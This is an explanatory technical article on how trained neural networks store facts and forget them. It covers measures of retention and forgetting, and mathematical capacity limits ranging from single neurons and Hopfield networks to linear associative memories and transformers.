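# Capacity Limits and Forgetting in Trained Neural Networks

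## What it means for a network to store, retain or forget something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. A computer turns the input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

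A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, with no separate table of facts. The number of weights usually stays the same throughout training, which limits how much the network can hold, known as its capacity. Further training changes the same weights that store earlier learning, so the network can lose some of what it learned, which is called forgetting. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described sudden, severe forgetting in small networks, which has since been called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

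### Weights and distributed storage

Training starts from examples, each of them an input $x_i$ with the output $y_i$ that the network ought to give. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on the size of each error. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write down the usual goal, which is to make the average loss of the network $f$ over $n$ examples as small as possible:

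$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The standard training method is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples, many thousands of times. Each example therefore affects a great many weights.

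This method works when the data are shuffled, because the weights then have to suit all the examples together. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that it assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that this assumption fails when the data arrive one subject at a time. Once the network moves on to the second subject, examples from the first no longer count toward the training loss, so a step that reduces the loss on the new examples can raise it on the old ones.

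What does it look like for many facts to share one set of numbers? A useful simplification treats each fact as an association between a key and a value. In the example of *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), "Paris" is the key, and it brings back the Eiffel Tower as its value. Both are lists of numbers (vectors). The classical way to store a pair is to multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a grid of products, and to add the grids of all the pairs together:

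$$S = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top + \dots$$

Take two facts. The first has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 1), the second the key (0.8, −0.6) and the value (1, −1). Their sum is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $S$ by the first key gives back (1, 1), and multiplying it by the second gives back (1, −1). Both facts are in the grid, and neither is in any one of its four numbers. If someone lowers the top left entry from 1.4 to 1.0, the two answers become (0.76, 1) and (0.68, −1): each fact is a little wrong and neither has vanished. (The recall is perfect to begin with only because these two keys stand at right angles.)

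Real networks are messier, but this picture still fits them fairly well. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) examines feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. These layers have almost the same algebraic form as a key-value memory. The paper conjectures that each key vector detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value vector represents the tokens that tend to follow it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues use the example of a sentence about somebody's hometown, where the key is the person's name together with the attribute "hometown", and the value is the city.

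Attention, the transformer's other main kind of layer, also has keys and values, but it computes them from the text the model is processing, and the computer discards them when the answer is complete. The model can therefore use a fact that a user has just typed into the prompt without storing it, because storage here means a lasting trace in the weights.

### Particular items, general rules and the bit

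Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model that the element of an invented entity named Myrorak is zoridium. A network can't infer this fact, so it has to memorise it. By contrast, a network that has learned the rule for addition can generalise, adding numbers that never appeared together in its training. Researchers usually distinguish memorisation from generalisation by testing a network on examples held back from training, because a network that had only memorised its sums would fail on new ones.

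No such test exists for arbitrary facts, because knowing everything about other entities does not help with Myrorak. This also makes arbitrary facts useful for research, since a network that answers correctly more often than chance must be using memory rather than inference. Real-world facts are rarely this arbitrary. Palit and colleagues note that the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, as a car model hints at a carmaker, so a correct answer may rely partly on memory and partly on a rule.

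The size of each part can be measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Choosing among 1,000 possible answers takes 9.97 bits, or about 10, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Suppose there are 1,000 manufacturers, of which 50 make cars. The rule that car models come from carmakers narrows the options for a car model from 1,000 to 50, which supplies about 4.3 bits, so only the remaining 5.6 must be memorized.

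Measuring in bits also counts partial knowledge. If a network assigns the correct answer a probability of one half, it holds nine of the fact's ten bits, even though it will often answer wrongly. A thousand unrelated facts of this kind amount to roughly 10,000 bits. Experiments on random and invented data have compared such totals with the number of weights.

### Forgetting, loss of access and erasure

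Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier material after later training, whatever its cause. The definition is based on behaviour because behaviour can be observed directly. The fall may be caused by loss of access, in which the information is still in the weights but the network no longer produces it, or by erasure, in which the weights no longer contain it.

Psychologists drew this distinction for human memory much earlier. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if its trace still exists and accessible if the person can find it. They read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students, with each group of words following the name of its category ("weapons", then "bomb" and "cannon"). Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered without any cues, and the other half did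 so with the category names printed in front of them. For lists of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%, from about 16 words to about 36. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions and differed only at the test, so the extra words must already have been in memory.

Some of the students given cues might have been guessing. A person who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list where cues had helped least among those with a reliable difference. Students with cues wrote 3.1 more correct words than students without, and guessing by free association would account for only 0.16 of a word. Every method for looking inside a network raises the same concern, that the test may supply the answer it is meant to detect.

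In the experiment, recalling a word with a cue proves that the word was available, but failing to recall it proves very little. About 12 of the 48 words stayed missing even with cues, and some other cue might have worked. The same holds for networks. One successful recovery is enough to establish that a network had lost access to a fact, provided that the recovery method did not supply the answer. Establishing erasure would require ruling out every possible recovery method, so in practice the evidence for it is a series of failed attempts. Erasure can also be partial, as when a fact worth ten bits loses four of them.

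An older technique needs no cue. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables by heart, waited, and timed himself learning them again. If the first learning took $L$ seconds and the second $W$ seconds, the savings were

$$Q = \frac{100\,(L-W)}{L-85}$$

per cent, where the 85 seconds stand for the time it took simply to recite eight rows twice without error. After a day he saved about a third of the original work, and after a month still a fifth. Savings can register a memory that recall misses, and Palit and colleagues cite work from the late 1980s that found them in neural networks too.

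Palit and colleagues also observed both kinds of forgetting within one run. They trained a transformer on biographies of invented people, then continued training it on new people only. In one arrangement, recall of one old group collapsed and then partly returned, although no old biographies had reappeared in the training data. The knowledge that returned must therefore have remained stored in the network during the collapse. Later in the same run, recall of that group declined slowly and did not recover. An observer who measured accuracy only once, at the bottom of the collapse, could not have known which kind of forgetting it was.

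A lack of access does not always result from forgetting. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that language models can encode answers they fail to produce, even when no later training could have caused the failure.

### Measures on the output

The plainest measure of retention compares accuracy $A$, or loss $L$, on the old material before and after the new training:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}},\qquad \Delta L = L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}},\qquad L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

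Here $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and the loss is measured in bits per item. When $\Delta A$ is zero, the network is right as often as before, but it may be right about different things, since ten facts lost and ten gained cancel out. It may also give the correct answers less probability. An answer whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 is still the top answer, while the loss on it rises from about 0.01 bits to nearly 1. The loss is also an average, so zero change in the loss can hide the same kind of cancellation. An accuracy of zero after training shows that the network does not produce the answers under that test, but the information may be entirely intact.

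How much a network appears to have retained can depend heavily on the test. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, describe a network that learns the ten handwritten digits in five tasks, two digits at a time. If the tester reveals which task an image belongs to, the network chooses between two digits instead of all ten. The accuracies on these two tests can differ widely, even though the weights are the same. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a related objection, that a difference in accuracy counts simple confusion between similar classes as forgetting.

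Accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to memory. When Palit and colleagues continued training a pretrained language model on documents full of new facts, its recall of old facts rose slightly at first because the model had become more likely to continue a sentence with an answer, whether right or wrong. Zhou guards against this by comparing the correct answer only with the seven other answers that would fit the question.

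With a long sequence of tasks, researchers want a single figure. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$, with $T$ tasks in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer as the average change between the moment a network finished learning a task and the end of the sequence:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved the earlier ones. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to start from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task before the last one came along, and to count losses as positive:

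$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}\right)$$

In one example, a network learns four tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the first task is 0.7 right after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each later task. The loss on the first task is 0.3 under average forgetting, which measures from the peak of 0.8, but only 0.2 under backward transfer, which measures from the initial 0.7.

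Even when gains and losses between tasks do not cancel out, a score of zero on either measure does not show that a network learned its tasks well, because a network that learns nothing has nothing to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared several methods on 20 tasks of rotated digits, including one that used 20 small separate networks, one per task. Its backward transfer was necessarily 0.00, because no later task changed an earlier network. Its average accuracy was 0.56 after one pass through the data, against 0.83 for a single network trained on the same data in shuffled order. For this reason, Chaudhry and colleagues report intransigence alongside forgetting. Intransigence is the accuracy that a network trained on all the data together reaches on the newest task, minus the accuracy that the sequential learner reaches on it.

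For verbatim text the natural measure is a reproduction rate. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data, lets it continue, and counts how often the continuation matches the original word for word:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{passages continued exactly}}{\text{passages tried}}$$

A rate of zero shows only that these openings, with this way of choosing tokens, did not make the model reproduce the passages. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a passage a probability of 0.9. The program will reproduce the passage every time if it always picks the most likely token, but only about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$) if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A tester who stops after 20 random attempts will probably see nothing. The rate can also overstate memorisation, because a model may continue a list of the months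 correctly without having memorised that particular page. Testing a comparison model that never saw the passages shows how much of the rate comes from such predictable text.

### Measures beneath the output

A linear probe bypasses the network's own output. The researcher freezes the network, records its internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers) for the old material, and trains a simple linear classifier to read the old answers from them. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in the accuracy of the best such probe:

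$$\text{Acc}(W_a f_a(X),Y)-\text{Acc}(W_b f_b(X),Y)$$

where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the network before and after the new training, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the probes fitted to each, and $X$ and $Y$ are the old inputs and labels.

If the drop is zero, a linear classifier can still use the activations to separate the old classes as well as before. This does not show that the network learned the separation from the old task, because the probe is itself trained on the old labels and may be able to use features the network learned for another purpose. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), an image classifier retrained without one of its ten classes had no memory of that class and scored 0% on it at the output, yet a probe recovered the class 45% of the time. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a probe's success does not straightforwardly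 imply that knowledge of the task remains.

A probe needs a baseline, which is the score it reaches on a network that never learned the material. Without one, a score of 60% or 80% is almost impossible to interpret.

A probe that performs at baseline does not prove that information was erased, because the information may have moved to another layer or taken a form that no linear classifier can read. A probe fitted to the old network and applied unchanged to the new one is even weaker evidence, because it fails if the features have merely shifted. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) corrected for such a shift with a linear map and recovered most of the lost probe accuracy, though some remained missing for nearly all of the training methods it tried. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) states that the concept of representation forgetting is not yet well established and lists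 several competing measures.

Testing for single facts requires a different kind of probe, because a classifier trained on the answers to some arbitrary facts cannot learn the answers to others. Gekhman and colleagues train their probe to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and test it on questions it has not seen. They pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and define knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so random guessing gives one half. This definition is useful because it applies to both the probe's scores and the network's output probabilities, which puts the two figures on the same scale.

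The relearning test is Ebbinghaus's method applied to weights. If a network needed $n_{\text{first}}$ training steps to reach some level of accuracy and needs $n_{\text{again}}$ steps to get back to it, then

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{n_{\text{again}}}{n_{\text{first}}}$$

Using $n_{\text{first}}$ as the denominator can easily overstate the saving from retained facts, because by the second round of learning the network may already be familiar with the names, the possible answers and the form of the question. This familiarity would speed up learning even if the network had forgotten every fact. Zhou therefore replaced $n_{\text{first}}$ with a control. Zhou taught the model one set of facts in full, but for the control set the model saw Myrorak in one sentence and zoridium in another, never the two together. After the same further training, the model relearned the taught facts about 0.7 of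 a training step sooner than it learned the controls, a saving of roughly 18% on the four or so steps that wholly new facts required. The effect is small, and the model had only partly forgotten the taught facts before relearning them.

Savings of zero show that the earlier learning does not speed up relearning with that particular training recipe. The information might still survive in a form that gradient descent does not use, or a wrong answer learned in the meantime might slow relearning by as much as the old trace speeds it up.

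### An invented example

Suppose a network learns 1,000 invented facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, and reaches 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps. Training on other material then lowers its accuracy on the old facts to 20%. A probe trained to tell the right answer from a wrong one still reaches 85% accuracy on facts left out of the probe's training. Retraining the network on the old facts restores 95% accuracy in 1,000 steps.

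| Measure | Score | Conclusion from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 75 points | The network has lost about four fifths of what it knew |
| Average forgetting and backward transfer, two tasks | 0.75 and −0.75 | The same, since the same two accuracies go into them |
| Linear probe | 85% | Most of the facts are still in the weights |
| Savings | 1 − 1,000/10,000 = 90% | Nearly all of the earlier learning survives |

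The network's 20% accuracy and the probe's 85% are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that 65% of the facts are hidden. The accuracy comes from a choice among 1,000 answers, while the probe's score comes from a choice between two, where guessing alone gives 50%. The fair comparison, following Gekhman and colleagues, applies the two-way test to the network's own output as well. If, for example, the output probabilities rank the right answer above the wrong one 80% of the time, the probe has found only five percentage points more than the output already contained. Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was then already present in the output probabilities, even though the right answer was not ranked first.

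The 90% savings figure also depends on which network is used for comparison. If a second network that has seen the same names and kinds of question, but none of the facts, learns the facts in 2,000 steps, the savings relative to that network are only 50%. The rest of the original 90% came from familiarity with the names and kinds of question.

A better experiment would retrain the network on 500 of the facts and test it on the other 500. If accuracy on the untouched half rises from 20% to 80%, those answers must have been in the weights, because the retraining did not include them and the first half contains nothing that would help in guessing them. The answers that account for the 15 points still missing could have been erased or could just be harder to retrieve. If accuracy on the untouched half stays at 20%, the quick relearning is no evidence that the individual answers survived, and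 the only remaining evidence for loss of access is the probe's five points.

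## Mathematical limits on how much a network can store

### The counting bound

Suppose a network has $P$ weights and the computer keeps each of them in $b$ bits. The weights then have at most $2^{Pb}$ possible settings. Now give the network $N$ random facts to memorise, each with $V$ equally likely answers. There are $V^N$ possible lists of answers, and no single setting can be right about two different lists. To be able to memorise whichever list comes up, the network needs at least as many settings as there are lists:

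$$2^{Pb}\ge V^N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Pb\ge N\log_2 V$$

A million 16-bit weights contain 16 million bits. If each fact has 1,000 possible answers, it takes 9.97 bits to store, so the network can hold at most about 1.6 million facts, regardless of its design or how long it trains. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead halves that limit.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves a version of this limit that also covers networks that store only some of the facts. A network of $B$ bits has room for $B/\log_2 V$ facts, and its average loss can be no lower than if it stored that many of the most frequently asked facts perfectly and guessed the rest. When all the questions are equally common, a network with half the bits needed to store every fact has at least about half the loss of pure guessing. When a few questions are much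 more common than the others, the lowest possible loss falls predictably as the number of bits grows. For example, if the frequency of the $x$-th most common question is proportional to $x^{-1.5}$, halving that loss takes four times the bits.

The bound assumes that the facts are random and that $b$ is finite. Any regularity among the facts would reduce the number of bits to be stored. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that a real-valued weight can store infinite information, because its digits never end. Many capacity theorems assume real-valued weights, so it is worth checking how many digits each theorem needs.

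### A single neuron

The oldest exact result concerns a single artificial neuron, which multiplies $d$ inputs by $d$ weights, adds the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The task is to reproduce random labels for $N$ random inputs. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the $2^N$ possible labellings such a neuron can produce.

Call that number $C(N,d)$ and add one more input. Every labelling the neuron could produce before carries over with at least one label for the new input. It carries over with both labels if some choice of weights gives the old labels and also puts the new input exactly on the border between + and −. That extra condition uses up one of the $d$ dimensions, so

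$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

At $N=2d$ the sum is exactly half the number of possible labellings, and for large $d$ the fraction a neuron can produce falls sharply around that point. A neuron with 100 weights can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150 inputs, but only about three in a billion of the labellings of 300. Its capacity is therefore two random labels, or two bits, per weight.

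Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 by another route. She calculated what share of all possible weight settings gives every label correctly. The share shrinks with each new example and vanishes at two per weight, so close to the limit the weights have to be set more and more precisely. Her method also covers a neuron whose total must clear zero by a safety margin $\kappa$, measured in standard deviations of that total:

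$$\frac{N}{d}=\frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and its cumulative distribution. With no margin this is 2. A margin of one standard deviation cuts it to 0.52, so tolerance for small disturbances costs about three quarters of the capacity.

### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores whole patterns and completes them from a damaged copy. It has $n$ units, each in state +1 or −1, with a weight between every pair. To store $N$ random patterns, one adds up a product for each of them (the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb):

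$$J_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\xi_i^k\xi_j^k$$

where $\xi_i^k$ is the state of unit $i$ in pattern $k$. In recall, each unit adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total.

When the network is exactly in pattern 1, that pattern contributes almost exactly $\xi_i^1$ to the total input to unit $i$, a signal of size 1 with the right sign. The other patterns contribute about $Nn$ terms of $\pm1/n$ with random signs, which add up to noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N/n}$. At 0.138 patterns per unit, this standard deviation is 0.371, so the signal is 2.7 times as large and only 0.36% of the units get the wrong sign.

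That sounds harmless, but the wrong units change the totals in the next round. They weaken the signal, and because the other patterns caused the errors, the network's state now leans slightly toward those patterns, which amplifies the noise. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out the full theory in the 1980s. For a network without random flips it comes down to

$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2r}}\right),\qquad r=\frac{N/n}{(1-C)^2},\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi r}}\;e^{-m^2/2r}$$

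Here $m$ is the share of correct units minus the share of wrong ones, $r$ is the variance of the noise, and $C$ measures how readily the units respond to a small push. At 0.138 patterns per unit, the solution has $m=0.967$ and noise of 0.453, so about 1.6% of the units are wrong. Above this load, the equations have no solution near $m=1$, mainly because of the amplified noise. If errors only weakened the signal ($C=0$), some recall would be possible up to $2/\pi\approx0.64$ patterns per unit.

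Past the limit the network does not just lose its oldest patterns. As Lepre (2026) recounts in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, it loses all of them at once. In bits the network is also far less efficient than the single neuron. A pattern of $n$ random states is worth $n$ bits, so $0.138n$ patterns amount to about 0.14 bits for each of the $n^2$ entries in the weight matrix. (The entries come in equal pairs, so the figure per independent weight is twice that.)

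### Patterns with few active units

A network can store many more patterns if only a few units are active in each. In such patterns, each unit is on (1) with a small probability $f$ and off (0) otherwise. The weights are formed after subtracting the average $f$ from each state, and scaled so that a unit that should be on receives a total input 1 higher than a unit that should be off. The noise in this input has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{fN/n}$, because units that are off add nothing to it.

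The threshold for switching on can't sit halfway between the two levels. Nearly all the units ought to be off, and false alarms among them must stay rarer than the $fn$ correct activations. That requires a threshold roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(1/f)}$ standard deviations above the off level, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The threshold also has to stay below 1, which gives, for small $f$,

$$\frac{N}{n}\approx\frac{1}{2f\ln(1/f)}$$

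With 1% of the units active, the formula allows about 10.9 patterns per unit, nearly eighty times the Hopfield figure. But a pattern with few active units carries only about $f\log_2(1/f)$ bits per unit, here 0.066 instead of 1. When the two expressions are multiplied, $f$ cancels, leaving $1/(2\ln 2)\approx0.72$ bits per entry of the weight matrix. As activity gets sparser, the number of patterns can therefore rise without limit, but the information per entry rises at most about fivefold.

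### Weights with a limited range

In 1986, Giorgio Parisi found a way to avoid the total collapse. Each new pattern moves every weight up or down by a step of $1/\sqrt n$, but no weight may go beyond $+A$ or $-A$. In his simulations, with a suitable $A$, the network always retained the last $0.04n$ patterns, however many it had been given.

To see why old patterns fade, follow a single weight. The patterns are random, so the weight wanders up and down between its two limits. As long as it touches neither, the step from an old pattern remains in it in full, with later steps added on top. When the weight runs into a limit, the cut-off wipes that step out: a weight that had started one step lower would end up in the same place. Lepre gives the strength of a pattern's trace after another $xn$ patterns as

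$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\sum_{k=1,3,5,\dots}\frac{1}{k^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{k^2\pi^2x}{8A^2}\right)$$

which starts at 1 and fades over roughly $A^2n$ patterns. The noise is the same for patterns of every age, so an old pattern becomes unreadable because its own signal has weakened. A larger $A$ makes the traces last longer but also makes the network noisier. The best compromise is near $A=0.35$, where the network can recall its last $0.0405n$ patterns, and beyond $A=0.755$ it cannot recall even the newest. Lepre's simulations of up to 6,400 units approach these predictions as the networks grow, though near the upper end of the range they keep more patterns than the theory allows.

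With 10,000 units, the network can recall the last 405 patterns, while an ordinary Hopfield network could hold about 1,380 just before its collapse. At the best value of $A$, the formula gives a pattern about 54% of its original trace in the weights at the point where the network can no longer recall it.

The number of steps between the limits also matters. A weight with $L$ steps on either side of zero takes about $L^2$ patterns to wander across its range. *Limits on the Memory Storage Capacity of Bounded Synapses* (Fusi and Abbott, 2007) found the same square law, but only if upward and downward changes balance precisely. In Parisi's model, memory lengthens in proportion to $n$ because the steps get finer as the network grows, and it would not do so with a fixed number of steps.

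Gradual forgetting also results if all the weights decay slightly whenever a new pattern arrives. In *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025) studied such a network with a learning rule inferred from recordings of brain activity. It recalled recent patterns and lost older ones, but if the decay was too slow, the same blackout occurred as in Hopfield's network. With this learning rule, unwanted overlaps with other patterns lowered the average input to every unit. As a result, units that should have been quiet made up 3–5% of the strongly active ones, compared with 20–25% when the calculation omitted this effect, and the capacity rose sharply.

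### Facts in a linear associative memory

A Hopfield network has to rebuild a pattern unit by unit, whereas a language model only has to pick the right answer from a fixed vocabulary. The grid of numbers that held two facts in the previous section is a small example of the usual model for this, a linear associative memory. Each subject $i$ has a key $e_i$ and each possible answer $j$ has a vector $u_j$, both of them lists of $d$ random numbers (embeddings). A $d\times d$ matrix $W$ gives every answer a score,

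$$s_{ji}=u_j^\top W e_i$$

and the answer with the highest score wins. Nichani and colleagues proved that the Hebbian sum $W=\sum_i u_ie_i^\top$ retrieves all $N$ facts correctly, with high probability, once $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. Storage therefore grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights. Keys at right angles to one another would allow only $d$ facts, since no more than $d$ such directions exist, so the memory owes its size to keys that overlap a little.

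Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit. A rough argument shows where it comes from. Suppose the correct answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer gets a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N/d$, and the largest of $N$ such scores is typically $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above zero. The correct answer wins if $\sqrt{2N\ln N}/d<1$, or

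$$d^2>2N\ln N$$

They prove that above this threshold some matrix almost certainly retrieves every fact, and below it no matrix does. To prove the first part, they construct such a matrix. A Hebbian sum on most of the coordinates stores most of the facts, and a small reserved block corrects the ones that came out wrong or too close.

The Hebbian sum alone needs $d^2>8N\ln N$. Its scores for correct answers vary as much as its scores for wrong ones, so the lowest correct score has to exceed the highest wrong one, which doubles the gap required and quadruples $d^2$. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) shows that the best matrix avoids this by raising all the correct scores to nearly the same level, just above the largest wrong ones, so that no capacity is used on facts that were already safe.

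With $d=1{,}000$, which gives a million weights, the best matrix stores about 46,500 facts and the Hebbian sum about 13,200. Both figures come from formulas that are exact only for infinitely large memories and become accurate slowly as the memory grows. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise the best matrix's figure to about 67,000. A fact that picks one of $N$ answers carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so the best matrix reaches $1/(2\ln2)\approx0.72$ bits per weight and the Hebbian sum 0.18. The figure of 0.72 is the same as for sparse patterns, where the signal also had to exceed the largest of many random disturbances.

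The logarithm comes from requiring the right answer to rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that the right answer score above the average of the highest-scoring fraction $r$ of its competitors, which guarantees it a place in the top $r$ of the ranking. The capacity is then a fixed number of facts per weight, about 0.25 for the top tenth and 0.12 for the top hundredth. The formula is Gardner's, with a margin $\kappa$ that depends on $r$. As $r$ approaches 1, where the right answer need only beat the average competitor, the capacity rises to Cover's two per weight.

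A real layer often passes its input through a narrower middle, which restricts the matrices it can represent. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that when the middle is a quarter as wide as the input, the two smaller matrices have half as many weights as the full one but keep about 62% of its capacity. They proved that this capacity is achievable, but proved that it is the maximum only for a simplified problem in which each fact has its own set of wrong answers. For a one-layer transformer, Nichani and colleagues proved that perfect recall is possible once there are about as many attention weights or feed-forward weights as facts, again up to logarithmic factors and given enough attention heads to pick out the subject and the relation.

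### Trained embeddings

These limits all assume the embeddings are random and fixed, so only the matrix stores anything. If training can adjust the embeddings too, the rest of the network can be far smaller. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). The width the transformers needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, and the number of weights outside the embedding table grew as the square of that logarithm.

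This is consistent with the counting bound once the count includes the embedding table. The table has a row for every entity and relation, and in these experiments the number of rows grew with the number of facts. For example, a model of width 20 would have 5,100 weights outside the table. At 16 bits each, those weights could hold fewer than two bits for each of 49,920 facts, but choosing among even 100 entities takes 6.6 bits. Most of the information would have to be in the embeddings.

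### Memorising with the square root of N weights

A more serious challenge to the counting bound is that about $\sqrt N$ weights can memorise $N$ items, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves this for feed-forward networks, and *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves it for transformers. A million yes-or-no labels would then need only about a thousand weights.

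Kajitsuka and Sato's transformer works in three stages. A feed-forward stage turns each token into a number. A single attention layer averages those numbers, giving each input sequence its own number. A second feed-forward stage looks up the label for that number. The network is only 14 units wide but about $\sqrt N$ layers deep.

The network uses its depth to unpack labels stored in its weights. For example, one weight can store the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1 as the binary fraction 0.1011. Doubling it gives 1.011, and the digit before the point is the first label. Removing that digit and doubling again gives the next label. A network can carry out each doubling with a few units, so one weight can store a long list of labels if it has enough digits.

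Kajitsuka and Sato calculate that each weight needs about $\sqrt N$ bits to memorise $N$ labels. For a million yes-or-no labels, a thousand weights of a thousand bits each provide a million bits, which is exactly what the counting bound requires. The construction therefore obeys the bound, storing the information in a few very long weights instead of many short ones. A thousand ordinary 16-bit weights could hold at most 16,000 such labels. Vardi and colleagues prove that any network that memorises with far fewer weights than items needs weights of such high precision.

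Even with unlimited precision, an ordinary feed-forward network with $P$ weights can't produce every labelling of more than about $P^2$ inputs, because it can't read out the extra digits. Labelling $N$ inputs therefore requires at least about $\sqrt N$ weights, and that many is enough only if the inputs are well separated. For arbitrary inputs, which may lie extremely close together, Kajitsuka and Sato cite an older proof that at least $(N-1)/2$ weights are necessary.

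A weight that packs a thousand labels needs $2^{1000}$ distinguishable values, and an error in a late digit changes the labels stored there. The associative memories tolerate rounding much better. Nichani and colleagues show that a coarsely rounded version of their matrix still works, using a number of bits per weight that grows at most as a power of $\log N$. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) has a similar theorem for a type of feed-forward layer: if every correct answer wins by some margin, rounding the weights finely enough changes none of the answers. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of random facts a network can store grows at most linearly with its total number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. This limit qualifies a comparison by Basareh and colleagues, who cite the square-root result and describe the linear growth found in earlier training experiments as substantially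 worse than theory allows.

### Whether training reaches the limit

A capacity theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent still has to find them. It can do so for the linear memory because each condition that a right answer score higher than a wrong one is a linear inequality in the entries of $W$. The solutions therefore form a single convex region, and training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a solution. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the Hebbian sum. Giorlandino and colleagues instead started from random weights and trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The resulting matrices stored far more than the Hebbian sum and somewhat more than the theoretical limit. The researchers attribute the excess over the limit to the small size of the memories they tested.

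Deeper networks have no such guarantee. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes and found that the number of facts they could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the theorem predicts. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality. Their proof that training succeeds applies to a different, simplified transformer, whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another and whose width equals its vocabulary size, so it has spare capacity. That model first learns which answers suit a relation, so when asked for the capital of France it names a random capital. It learns to take the subject into account only later. Nobody has proved that training a full transformer brings it near the counting bound, and the measurements that Basareh and colleagues cite, of about 2 and 3.6 bits per weight, are well below the 16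 or 32 bits that computers usually use to store each weight.

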